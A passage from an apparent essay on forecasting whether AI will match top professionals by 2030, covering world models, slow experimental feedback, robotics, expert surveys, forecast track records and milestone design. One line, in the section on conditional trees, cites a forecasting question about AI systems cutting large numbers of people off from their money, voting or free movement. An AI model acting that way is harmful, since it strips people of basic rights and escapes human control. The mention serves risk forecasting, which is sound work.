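LeCun thinks the method is at fault. He wants AI to learn a world model. In a talk reported by Brown University (2026), he defines this as a system that predicts what happens next, given the current state of the world and an imagined action. A system with a good world model can compare the likely results of several actions and pick the best one before acting.

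Learning such a model from video is hard because nobody can predict every detail. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* gives LeCun's example of a dropped bottle. We know that it will fall and perhaps splash, but not where each drop will land. A system that has to predict every pixel averages the possibilities and produces a blur. LeCun's alternative, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), turns each scene into a shorter, abstract description that can leave out the drops but still include the fall. It then learns to predict the next description.

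The results so far are promising but modest. LeCun says that his group's video models can detect physically impossible events in videos. When Meta released V-JEPA 2 in June 2025, it reported that a version trained on a further 62 hours of robot recordings could control robot arms in laboratories that were not in its training data. The arms succeeded in picking up and moving unfamiliar objects in 65–80% of attempts. Meta also released three new tests of physical understanding, on which people scored 85–95%. On one of them, which involves judging whether a video shows something impossible, the video models did little better than chance. Those models are now well over a year old, but in April 2026 LeCun still said that the intelligence of robots was nowhere near that of cats and dogs.

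LeCun's argument has held up much better on physical skill than on abstract reasoning. In 2024 he said language models were not good for reasoning, planning, mathematics or using tools. Two years later he asked in his slides why AI could write code and win mathematical olympiads but couldn't clear the dinner table. He also has a financial interest in the outcome, because his new company, AMI Labs, has raised about $1 billion to build world models.

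Even if LeCun is right about world models, building them may not require robots. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he says intelligence needs grounding in some reality, which could be simulated. A system could then practise far faster than a child can play, as long as the simulation was accurate enough.

### Trial times and the speed of discovery

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton, leading reinforcement learning researchers, argue that AI cannot go far beyond human knowledge by imitating human data. They expect future systems to learn mainly by acting and observing the results. They also want the reward to depend on what happens in the world rather than on a person's opinion of a plan. If a person scores ideas before anyone has tried them, the system can't learn to produce good ideas that the person underrates.

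Si and his colleagues' experiments on research ideas support this, since reviewers who read the AI's ideas on paper rated them too highly. Silver and Sutton's own example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind mathematics system that started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated around 100 million more by trying to prove things and checking the results.

AlphaProof could do this because a computer checks a proof in seconds or minutes. A biologist who wants to know whether a change to a cell has worked may have to wait days for the cells to grow. Suppose training takes a million scored attempts. If each attempt at writing a program takes ten minutes, including the tests, 10,000 copies of a model can finish in 17 hours. If each attempt is a laboratory experiment that takes five days, 1,000 automated benches running continuously would need almost 14 years. The kind of reinforcement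 learning that quickly improved AI in mathematics and programming is therefore impractical for most laboratory work, unless systems can learn from far fewer attempts.

The wait also limits how much a trained system can speed up research. If each round consists of thinking about the last result and then running the next trial:

total time = number of rounds × (thinking time + trial time)

In the table below, a problem takes 50 consecutive rounds. A person thinks for two days in each round, and AI thinks 100 times faster.

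| Time for one trial | Example | Person | AI | How much faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | Testing a program | 100 days | 28 hours | 85 times |
| 5 days | Growing cells | 350 days | 251 days | 1.4 times |
| 6 months | Growing a crop | 25.3 years | 25 years | 1.01 times |

Making the AI think faster would change nothing in the bottom two rows. To finish that work sooner, it has to use fewer rounds, run more trials at once, or replace trials with calculation. If better choices cut the number of rounds for the cells from 50 to 20, the work would take 100 days, 3.5 times faster than a person. Running trials at once helps when they don't depend on each other's results, though each one still costs money and uses materials.

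Replacing trials with calculation can save the most time, but it usually needs a lot of data. AlphaFold, another Google DeepMind system, predicts the shape of a protein in minutes, where laboratory work had often taken months or years. Its developers trained it on roughly 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had determined over about 50 years, and few scientific fields have a collection like that.

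These limits are a strong reason to doubt forecasts that AI will rapidly transform medicine or farming, but a much weaker reason to doubt that it will match professionals, who also have to wait for the cells. An AI system that took 350 days would have equalled the person in the table. The 2030 target asks only for solutions at least as good as those of 90th-percentile professionals, so the main obstacle is that AI may not get enough experience to learn good judgement in fields with slow trials. Human experts in those fields learn from a few hundred experiments and the published work of others. AI systems can read all that published work, but they miss many failed experiments, which laboratories rarely publish.

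### Moravec's paradox and the state of robotics

If the target includes physical work, AI has to act in the world as well as learn from it. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts much more easily than they could match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. He thought evolution explained this. Animals have been perceiving and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and do it so well that we don't notice how hard it is. Abstract reasoning is recent, and people are probably not very good at it.

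LeCun's favourite examples are a ten-year-old who can fill a dishwasher without practice and a 17-year-old who learns to drive in 20 hours. Both exaggerate how quickly people learn. Before those 20 hours, the 17-year-old has spent about 100,000 waking hours seeing, moving and judging distances. A robot has to get that earlier experience from somewhere. Driverless taxis already work in several American cities, but only within areas their operators have prepared, and their developers needed many years of driving data.

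Published results from 2025 give a baseline for household work, though robots may have improved considerably since:

- Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company, reported in *π0.5* that its robots could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in the training data. The company had used about 400 hours of recordings of mobile robots in around 100 homes, and most of the training examples came from other robots and the web.
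- The BEHAVIOR Challenge tested 50 long household tasks in a realistic simulation. Contestants could train on 200 demonstrations of each task, so the tasks themselves were familiar. The winning system still scored only 26%, even with credit for partly finished work.

The gap between these results fits the evidence on long tasks in general better than it fits Moravec's paradox. Robots can now do many short actions in unfamiliar places, but they often fail when a job needs dozens of actions in a row. Physical mistakes are also harder to undo than mistakes in a program. A robot can pick up a dropped fork but can't repair a broken glass. If one move in 50 breaks something, a robot that clears 20 items from a table, one move each, will break something on about a third of its attempts.

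Robot data used to be very scarce, because developers have to collect it with real machines or by recording people, whereas text was already available on the internet. The supply of robot data is now growing quickly. In November 2025 the company Generalist AI said it had 270,000 hours of recordings of objects being handled, and was adding 10,000 hours a week. At that rate the collection would nearly triple within a year. It was already 17 times the number of hours a child is awake in the first four years of life. The figures are the company's own, and an hour of recorded factory work may teach a robot less than an hour of play teaches a child, who chooses what to try next. But forecasters who expect robots to improve slowly for lack of data should first consider this growth.

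π0.5 also offers some support for Chalmers's view that practical skill and knowledge from text are not far apart. He cites work in which researchers needed only brief training to adapt a language model's internal representations for physical action. If that continues to hold, better language models will help robots too, and the delay between the two may be shorter than Moravec's paradox suggests.

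### How the claims change the 2030 forecast

The claim that thinking requires senses should hardly change the forecast date. The leading models already take in images, so anyone who thinks any sensory input is enough has no reason to expect a delay. If thinking required a body, AI should fail even at problems that involve no physical work, and AI's results in mathematics are strong evidence against that.

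If LeCun is right that language models can't learn efficiently enough, the effect is larger, because the trends that forecasters extrapolate come from the wrong kind of system. A forecaster can allow for this possibility without accepting his view. After allowing for slowdowns, Forecaster A gave a 36% chance of success by 2030. Suppose A had assumed that LeCun was wrong, but now thinks there is a 15% chance that he is right. If A puts the chance of success by 2030 at only 5% in that case, the new figure is 0.85 × 36% + 0.15 × 5%, or 31%. World models might arrive sooner than expected, but someone would still have to develop them, test them in many fields and make them cheap enough within about four years.

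The need for feedback matters most, and its effect depends on which ten fields the forecaster lists. The target allows AI to fail in two fields, so if only two depend on slow experiments, the claim can come true even if AI fails in both. If four do, AI has to match professionals in at least two of them. A forecaster who chose mathematics, programming and law would therefore get an earlier date than one who chose chemistry, agriculture and medicine, even if they agreed about AI.

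Slow trials also make the real deadline earlier. If judges need 18 months to find out whether a solution works, the AI system has to submit it by the end of June 2029 for the result to be known by 31 December 2030. The forecaster can either write that earlier date into the target or let the judges finish after 2030 if the system submitted its solutions in time.

### When physical tasks belong in the target

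Physical tasks belong in the target when the decision behind the forecast depends on them. A government planning for the loss of warehouse and building jobs needs to include them, as does anyone who uses Cotra's self-sufficient AI population, but a university deciding how to train theoretical physicists can leave them out. Metaculus included the robotic assembly of a model car in its strong AGI question, so slow progress in robotics alone could delay the answer by years.

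Adding physical work can lower the probability sharply. If the non-physical version has a 31% chance of coming true, and robots have a 30% chance of matching skilled workers by the same date when it does, the wider target has about a 9% chance. The forecaster should publish both figures, since readers couldn't tell from a single low number which part of the target seems unlikely.

Scientific problems fall between the two, because they require experiments that the problem solver does not always have to perform. Many senior scientists direct experiments that other people carry out. The 2030 target currently rules out human help, so an AI chemist would need robotic hands. It would be better to let the system send written instructions to technicians, who would follow them without suggesting improvements, and to count their wages in its costs. The human professionals should work under the same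 rule, since a skilled technician often notices a mistake and quietly corrects it.

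## Using surveys, panels and individual predictions

AI researchers, superforecasters, users of forecasting sites and heads of AI companies give dates for human-level AI that differ by more than 20 years. Before relying on any of these dates, a forecaster needs to know who gave it, what question they were answering, and how their earlier forecasts turned out.

### AI Impacts' surveys of researchers

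AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It ran the latest round in December 2024 but published the results only in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 people remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake. Their combined forecast gives a 50% chance by 2042 of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), in which machines do every task better and more cheaply than people.

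| Round | Respondents | 50% date for every task (HLMI) | 50% date for all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The 2138 date comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which put full automation 122 years away. The two dates for 2024 are 56 years apart, which raises the same puzzle about question wording as in earlier survey rounds.

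The HLMI date barely moved for six years, then moved 12 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 rounds. A separate survey from late 2019, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), also found little change before the jump. Its respondents gave a 50% chance by 2060. Those who had also answered in 2016 moved their date from 2062 to 2076, but the group was too small for that change to be statistically significant. The release of ChatGPT between the 2022 and 2023 rounds is the most likely reason for the jump. AI Impacts also drew respondents from six venues in 2023, up from two, so a different mix of people may explain some of it.

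Changes of a year or two in a survey's forecast date aren't meaningful. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that calculating the date involves fitting a curve to each person's answers and combining the curves, and that both steps take judgement. One AI Impacts publication gives the 2022 survey's date as 2060, and another gives 2059.

A common worry is that people who already expect dramatic progress are more likely to reply. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which mainly describes the 2023 round, says that the group pays respondents and keeps the invitation vague to prevent this. Only about 10% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. The known biases may even make the forecast date for HLMI too late. People who took their first degree in Asia replied less often than average and expected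 HLMI earlier. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented too, because those companies now publish less at the six venues.

The larger problem is that the respondents answered almost two years ago, before AI had won a mathematical olympiad gold medal or settled any famous problem. In a small, more recent poll in October 2026, the publication Cybernews asked 103 researchers about AGI, which it defined as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% expected it in three to five years.

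In the same poll, 52.4% said AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough. Since 66% thought AGI already existed or would arrive within five years, at least 18% must have held both views. So a researcher who says current methods are not enough may still expect AGI soon.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys the same people in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), so it can track whether individuals change their minds. The panel includes AI scientists, people from industry, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. The institute also asks members of the public the same questions.

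In the wave of 20 April to 11 May 2026, the median date for AGI was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median member of each group thought 80% likely. On that assumption, the experts' distribution is very wide, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying the experts' probabilities by 80% removes the assumption and gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The chance then reaches 50% in about 2057, seven years later than the experts' median of 2050. These figures are approximate because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.

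Panel members changed their views slowly. The institute asked 264 experts and superforecasters to rate, on a ten-point scale, how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040, and asked them again nine months later. Experts raised their average rating by 0.2 points and superforecasters by 0.4.

Panel members predicted that 23% of the panel would choose the "rapid" scenario as the best description of AI in 2030. The panel's first report presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030, and that figure was widely repeated. But every member could be certain that a slower scenario would fit better and still expect 23% of colleagues to disagree. After a critic who writes as titotal pointed out the problem, the Forecasting Research Institute corrected the wording in the report and in *Introducing LEAP*.

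### Metaculus and the heads of AI companies

Anyone can forecast on Metaculus and update at any time, so its medians can change faster after news than survey results can. Metaculus's list of AGI questions for 26 July 2026 puts strong AGI at October 2032, about eight years earlier than the forecast made in October 2022. The forecast for weak AGI is August 2028, close to its original date, even though AI has improved greatly.

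One possible reason is that somebody has to run the weak question's four tests, and AI companies gain little from a good score on *Montezuma's Revenge*. Answers to the weak question may therefore depend more on when someone will bother to run the tests than on when AI could pass them.

The heads of AI companies give the earliest dates. Demis Hassabis's current estimate for AGI is 2028 or 2029. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei wrote that AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields "could come as early as 2026". That sentence cannot turn out to be false because of the word "could". OpenAI's date of March 2028 is a target for building an automated AI researcher, not a forecast for AGI.

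The heads of AI companies are worth listening to because they see unreleased models and internal results that outsiders can't. They also have a strong commercial interest in predicting early dates, which help them raise money and recruit staff. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI are spending sums that make sense only if AI becomes far more useful within a few years, so a company head who privately expected AGI in 2045 would have little reason to say so.

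### Forecasts that were too slow

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the 2022 forecasting tournament that Hadshar describes, included questions about several AI results that have since occurred. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) compares the forecasts with the outcomes. The table shows the probability each group assigned to the outcomes that had occurred by mid-2025.

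| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Better language models raised all four results at once, so the tournament is closer to one large surprise than to four. If the results had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would have given the combination a 1 in 32,000 chance. The surprise was still larger for the superforecasters than for the experts. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly by forecasting world events months to a year or two ahead, where assuming that little will change usually works well.

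Most of LEAP's early forecasts also predicted slower progress than occurred. Benjamin Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, compared several of them with outcomes in his October 2026 review.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most of the panel) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming problems), end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above the average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
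| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

The panel's forecasts for METR's 80% time horizon went out of date even faster. When the April 2026 wave opened, the best model's horizon was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, before the wave had closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes. (Naam's figure for the same model is about four hours. Using METR's instead would make the 80% dates in the earlier extrapolation about six weeks later.)

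The experts' longer forecast is harder to defend. Their median date for an 80% horizon of eight hours was 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Going from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of 2026 implies a doubling about every seven months, but then reaching eight hours by the end of 2030 implies one only about every 39 months. The experts apparently expected progress to slow sharply in 2027, although METR's data showed no sign of a slowdown. Superforecasters gave 2028, which implies a milder slowdown.

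The largest error was in mathematics. The median researcher in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey expected a result like OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof in about 2054, which was 28 years too late if the proof holds up. Todd had given a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted such a result, and Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

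Todd gives two main reasons for his own errors. Early in 2025, he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how percentage scores rise. When ability grows exponentially, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, so scores on a benchmark can stay very low for a year and then rise quickly.

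### Forecasts that were too fast

A website called AI Forecast Ledger logs prominent public predictions about AI and checks them against what happened. By 4 September 2026 it had settled five of its 11 forecasts, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). Only one had come true, the prediction that AI would win gold at the mathematical olympiad by 2025. The site marked these four as misses:

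- Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, expected AI to make radiologists obsolete by 2021.
- Dario Amodei expected AI to be writing 90% of code by the end of 2025.
- Elon Musk expected AI to be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- Sam Altman expected AI agents to join the workforce in 2025.

The site picks the "loudest" predictions, so one success in five is weak evidence about forecasts in general. It does show how badly the boldest forecasts can fail, and three of the four misses came from people who run AI companies. Some misses were larger than others. Musk's claim was far from true when its deadline passed, but agents were already doing some paid work in 2025, and the dispute is over how much would count as joining the workforce.

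Todd is less critical of the company heads. He thinks their predictions were only a little too optimistic, and that when they said something would take six months, it usually took six to 18. Applying the same ratio to Hassabis's prediction would put AGI between 2028 and about 2035. But Todd's rule is based on short-range predictions about products and benchmarks, and nobody yet knows whether it holds for AGI.

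Forecasters outside the companies have also overestimated the pace of progress. For example, they expected scores on SWE-bench Verified to reach 90% in 2025. Even *AI 2027*, one of the more accurate forecasts, predicted somewhat faster progress than has occurred. Most forecasters were right that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

Todd's review has its own bias. He had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, and most of the forecasts he scores have numerical answers, such as benchmark results and revenue, which are the measures AI companies compete hardest on. A review of forecasts about household robots, drug approvals or company profits might have found much less underestimation.

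### How far to shorten a date

Forecasters' errors on other questions don't show how much to correct a late date for AGI, because those errors differ enormously in size. In December 2024, researchers expected AI to take about 29 years to solve a famous mathematical problem. It took less than two, so they had overestimated the wait by a factor of about 17. Dividing their 18-year forecast for HLMI by the same factor would give about one year, but machines have plainly not been doing every task better and more cheaply than people since early 2026.

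Correcting for a different past error gives a different date for HLMI. In August 2025 Todd expected FrontierMath scores to reach 97% in 2030, and they were nearly there after 13 months, so he overestimated the wait by a factor of four or five. The same correction would put HLMI in about 2028 or 2029. Forecasts about GDP and employment needed no correction, and using them as the guide would leave HLMI at 2042.

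There is also good reason to expect smaller errors in forecasts of general ability than in forecasts of benchmark scores. A benchmark score can jump when developers find a training method that suits one kind of problem. The 2030 target also depends on fields where no such method has worked yet. A forecaster can greatly underestimate progress in mathematics and still be about right on medicine or law, or even overestimate progress there.

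People also revise their forecasts after being wrong. The researchers surveyed in 2024 gave an earlier date than those surveyed in 2023, partly because of what happened in between. Anyone who moves that date even earlier to account for errors made in 2022 may be correcting the same mistake twice.

The record still justifies trusting a steady trend more than a panel's median when forecasting a benchmark score a year or two ahead. Forecasters should also be suspicious when a panel expects a trend to slow abruptly but gives no reason, as the experts did with their 39-month doubling time. And they should give early dates more probability than the panel does, although the record can't establish how much more.

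### Combining a panel's date with a trend

A forecaster can average a panel's date with an estimate from trends instead of simply adopting it, provided both are about the same target. AI Impacts' date of 2042 can't be used this way for the 2030 claim, because its target, HLMI, includes physical work. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition is much closer to the claim but stricter, because it requires every mainly non-physical occupation, while the claim requires only eight fields out of ten.

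The forecasts also have to be compared under the same conditions. Without the assumption that AGI arrives before 2100, the panel's 50% date is about 2057, 31 years from the end of 2026. Forecaster A can represent the trend-based view. After allowances for a slowdown and for the possibility that LeCun is right, A's median is roughly the end of 2033, seven years away.

Errors in dates like these tend to be multiples of the wait, so it makes sense to average by multiplying. If the panel gets a weight of w:

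combined wait = (panel's wait)^w × (trend's wait)^(1 − w)

With a weight of one third on the panel, the weighted geometric average of the waits is 31^(1/3) × 7^(2/3), or 11.5 years, which gives a median in mid-2038. An ordinary weighted average would give 15 years, or 2041, but it is very sensitive to the later date. If the panel's wait were 61 years instead of 31, the ordinary average would increase by ten years and the geometric average by only three.

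The 2030 claim needs a probability, not a median. The panel's chance of about 20% by 2039 comes to about 6% by the end of 2030, if the probability builds up evenly from the end of 2026. A gives 31%. The combined probability is then:

1/3 × 6% + 2/3 × 31% = 23%

The weights are a judgement, but they have a modest effect on the estimate. Equal weights give 19%, and putting four fifths of the weight on the trend gives 26%. Raising the panel's 6% to 10%, to allow for its stricter definition, adds only one or two points.

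The trend deserves more weight here because the panel has underestimated the pace of measurable progress, and its members answered before GPT-6 Astra, the Navier–Stokes announcement and METR's study of Anthropic. The panel still deserves some weight, because its members include economists and policy researchers who may have thought of obstacles that A has missed. But the two estimates aren't independent. Panel members have seen METR's chart, and A has already allowed for a slowdown, as some of them probably did. Averaging the estimates counts that slowdown twice, so a forecaster who has worked through the arguments for a later date in detail should give the panel less weight than one who has only extended a trend.

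## Choosing milestones that tell the views apart

A forecaster can treat the 23% chance for the 2030 claim as a weighted average of its chances under two views. On the early view, AI is improving at open-ended work about as fast as at tasks that a program can score. On the late view, it improves much more slowly where no program can check the answer. Suppose the forecaster gives the early view a 40% chance of being right and the late view 60%. If the claim has a 50% chance on the early view and a 5% chance on the late view, its overall probability is 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 5% = 23%.

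People who hold these views expect different things in 2027, 2028 and 2029, so the forecaster does not have to wait until the end of 2030 to learn which view is right. But a milestone helps only if it is much more likely on one view than on the other.

### How far a milestone can move a forecast

Bayes' rule gives the new probability of the early view after a milestone happens:

new probability = (40% × chance if early) ÷ (40% × chance if early + 60% × chance if late)

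Suppose a milestone has an 80% chance of happening by its date if the early view is right and a 20% chance if the late view is right. If it happens, the probability of the early view rises from 40% to 0.32 ÷ (0.32 + 0.12), or 73%. If the date passes without it, that probability falls to 0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.48), or 14%. The chance that the 2030 claim is true becomes 38% if the milestone happens and 11% if it doesn't.

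The table compares this milestone with two poor ones.

| Milestone | Chance if early | Chance if late | Overall chance | Early view if it happens | Early view if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well chosen | 80% | 20% | 44% | 73% | 14% |
| Too easy | 90% | 80% | 84% | 43% | 25% |
| Too hard | 2% | 0.2% | 0.9% | 87% | 40% |

The easy milestone will probably happen, but that would move the forecaster's estimate by only three points. Its absence would move the estimate more, but there is only a 16% chance of that. The hard milestone has the highest likelihood ratio, since it is ten times as probable on the early view as on the late one. But it almost certainly won't happen, and the forecaster would learn almost nothing from its absence. A milestone due in December 2030 might separate the views perfectly, but it would come too late, because the claim itself would be about to be settled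 and nobody would have time to prepare.

People can accidentally choose milestones that are too easy. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu offered to bet against fast progress. Their list of milestones included a score above 80% on every subject in MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, and a robot that could unload a dishwasher at close to human speed. Barnett later expected to lose, and said in a comment on *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* that he hadn't realised past trends already pointed to a loss unless progress slowed a lot. Barnett could have seen this by extending the trend to the milestone's date, which takes a few minutes.

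Large software projects have become too easy in the same way. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the 50% time horizon on easily checked software tasks is about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks. Its author had expected it to be about four times as long. Someone who holds the late view can accept this, because a program can check these tasks.

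A forecaster who is unsure where to set a milestone's threshold can set two, one easier and one harder. *Hurtling through 2026* does this for several milestones. The harder version for computer games required AI to make an original text adventure from a one-paragraph prompt, with at least ten hours of play as good as *Counterfeit Monkey*, a well-regarded example. By mid-2026 AI had probably met the easier version but clearly not the harder one. Using both versions gave a lower and an upper bound on its ability, whereas either alone would have given only one.

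### Working backwards and asking opponents

Forecasters can find candidate milestones by working back from the 2030 target. To meet it, an AI system must handle situations that nobody has explained to it, solve problems that specialists have failed to solve, and choose questions worth answering. It must also improve during a long project and, in some fields, respond to the results of physical experiments. Forecasters can then ask which of these abilities AI would have to show by 2027 or 2028 for the 2030 claim to remain likely, and which of those abilities it will still lack according to people who hold the late view.

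The people who hold the late view are the best judges of the second question. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* (February 2026), Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus accepted that language models had solved some open mathematical problems, but argued that success on particular tasks doesn't show flexibility in new situations. More benchmark records or theorems would therefore do little to change their minds. Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions* includes a more useful milestone from Dwarkesh Patel, who thinks models can't learn on the job. He describes an AI that does his small business's taxes from start to finish as well as a competent manager could in a week, including finding the missing receipts and emailing people for invoices. His median date is 2028.

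Patel's test is about messy work, where the two sides disagree most. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists the nature of the gap between clean and messy work as one of the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting.

Opponents don't always know what would change their minds, and they may break the problem up in different ways. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how researchers asked 22 people who disagreed about the danger from AI many conditional questions about the same outcome, then compared which events mattered to whom. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests that each person also use an opponent's breakdown of the problem and fill in their own probabilities. They may find that they disagree about only one part.

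### Conditional trees

The Forecasting Research Institute has also tested a more systematic procedure. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, interviewed 21 experts on AI and its risks and three superforecasters, for about an hour each. The final outcome in their study was human extinction caused by AI before 2100, so the questions themselves are of little use for dating human-level AI, but the method works for any distant outcome:

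1. The interviewee gives a probability for the final outcome.
2. They think of events that have at least a 10% chance of happening by an early date, such as 2030, and that would greatly change this probability. They choose the best one and give the new probability if it happens.
3. They do the same for two later dates. The chain of events and probabilities is a conditional tree.
4. A team of writers turns each event into an exact question, and adjusts any threshold that makes the answer almost certain.
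5. Forecasters estimate how likely each event is and how much it would change their probability of the final outcome.

The interviews produced 75 questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each, which helped the researchers cut the list to 13, including two popular questions from forecasting sites. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each of the 13. Eleven experts answered three or six questions each.

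McCaslin and colleagues rank the questions by how much uncertainty the answer should remove. They measure uncertainty by entropy, which for a probability p is:

H(p) = −p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 1 at a probability of 50% and 0 at certainty. A question's score is the average drop in entropy once the answer is known, weighted by how likely each answer is, as a share of the entropy beforehand. On average, the well-chosen milestone in the table above would remove 28% of the uncertainty about which view is right, the easy one 1.4%, and the hard one 0.7%.

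Among questions due to be settled by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative to the superforecasters as popular questions from forecasting sites. But the best real questions still scored far below 28%. The top one for 2030 was about AI systems cutting off large numbers of people from their money, from voting or from moving freely. It removed 3.6% of the superforecasters' uncertainty on average. Most of that came from one person, who gave the event a 0.5% chance but, if it happened, would have raised their extinction estimate from 0.1% to 10%.

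That answer reflects a wider tendency among interviewees to suggest dramatic, unlikely events over duller, more probable ones, which the 10% minimum did not fully prevent. The quick filter was also unreliable. A question about AI systems buying things on their own came second in the experts' ratings for 2030, even though both groups had earlier ranked it in the bottom half. All the scores rest on people's predictions about how they would change their minds, and nobody can check most of those predictions until the questions start to resolve in 2030.

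### METR's pilot with the institute

In August 2025, METR and the institute published a pilot study that applied conditional questions to the speed of AI progress. Eight experts in AI or AI forecasting and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that progress would triple in speed before 2029, meaning that a two-year period would have as much progress as the six years from the start of 2018. They then estimated it again, supposing AI had achieved certain results by 2027.

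Without any such result, the experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. If AI did better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the medians were 20.5% and 18%. Both groups would have learned little from AI beating people on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that take about a day, because many of them already expected it by 2027.

The month-long projects would have almost ended the disagreement, even though the experts' median barely changed. A forecaster who asked only the experts would have discarded this milestone. For such cases, McCaslin and colleagues separately measure the value of discrimination, the amount by which a question should shrink the disagreement between two people.

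The superforecasters and the experts agreed about the speed of progress but not about its effects. Even supposing that progress had tripled in speed, the superforecasters thought extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving in a year, were far less likely than the experts did. The sample was very small, and answers to several questions differed by factors of hundreds or more, so a few different participants could easily change the medians.

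### The Marcus–Brundage wager

Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage are a sceptic and an optimist who did agree on a list. In December 2024 Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, set out ten tasks:

- Four that an ordinary adult could do: following a new film, understanding a new novel, writing short biographies without invented facts, and learning almost any new video game within hours.
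- Two for experts: writing legal briefs without invented cases, and writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code.
- Four at the limit of human ability: writing Pulitzer-quality books, writing Oscar-quality screenplays, making Nobel-quality discoveries, and converting published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

If AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity, and otherwise Brundage gives $20,000. Someone betting purely for money should take Brundage's side only if they were more than 91% sure of winning (20,000 ÷ 22,000). But both men have promised to donate their stake whoever wins, so the odds only roughly indicate what Brundage believes.

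Because Brundage needs eight tasks to win, the overall result is less useful than the results on individual tasks. An AI system that failed at the books, the screenplays and the discoveries could manage seven at most, so he needs at least one of those three, and hardly any professional could do any of them. A win for Brundage would therefore be strong evidence for the early view, but a loss would be weak evidence for the late one, because AI could match strong professionals in every field in 2027 and he would still lose.

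At the end of 2025 Taylor judged that AI could perhaps do the reading task but could not do any four of the ten. In January 2025, Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance, but several tasks look much closer now. OpenAI's agents have translated their Navier–Stokes proof into Lean, although the wager requires success on all 20 papers, from different areas of mathematics. Leading models can also finish a week of programming and do well in unfamiliar games. The judges may have to decide whether a famous theorem counts as a Nobel-quality discovery, and how much human involvement is too much. Marcus may still be the favourite, but 83% now looks too high.

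### The Kapor–Kurzweil wager

In 2002 Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass a Turing test by the end of 2029. Under the rules in *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002), three judges each hold two-hour text conversations with the computer and with three people. The computer has to convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank all four by how human they seem, and the computer's median rank has to be at least as high as that of two of the people.

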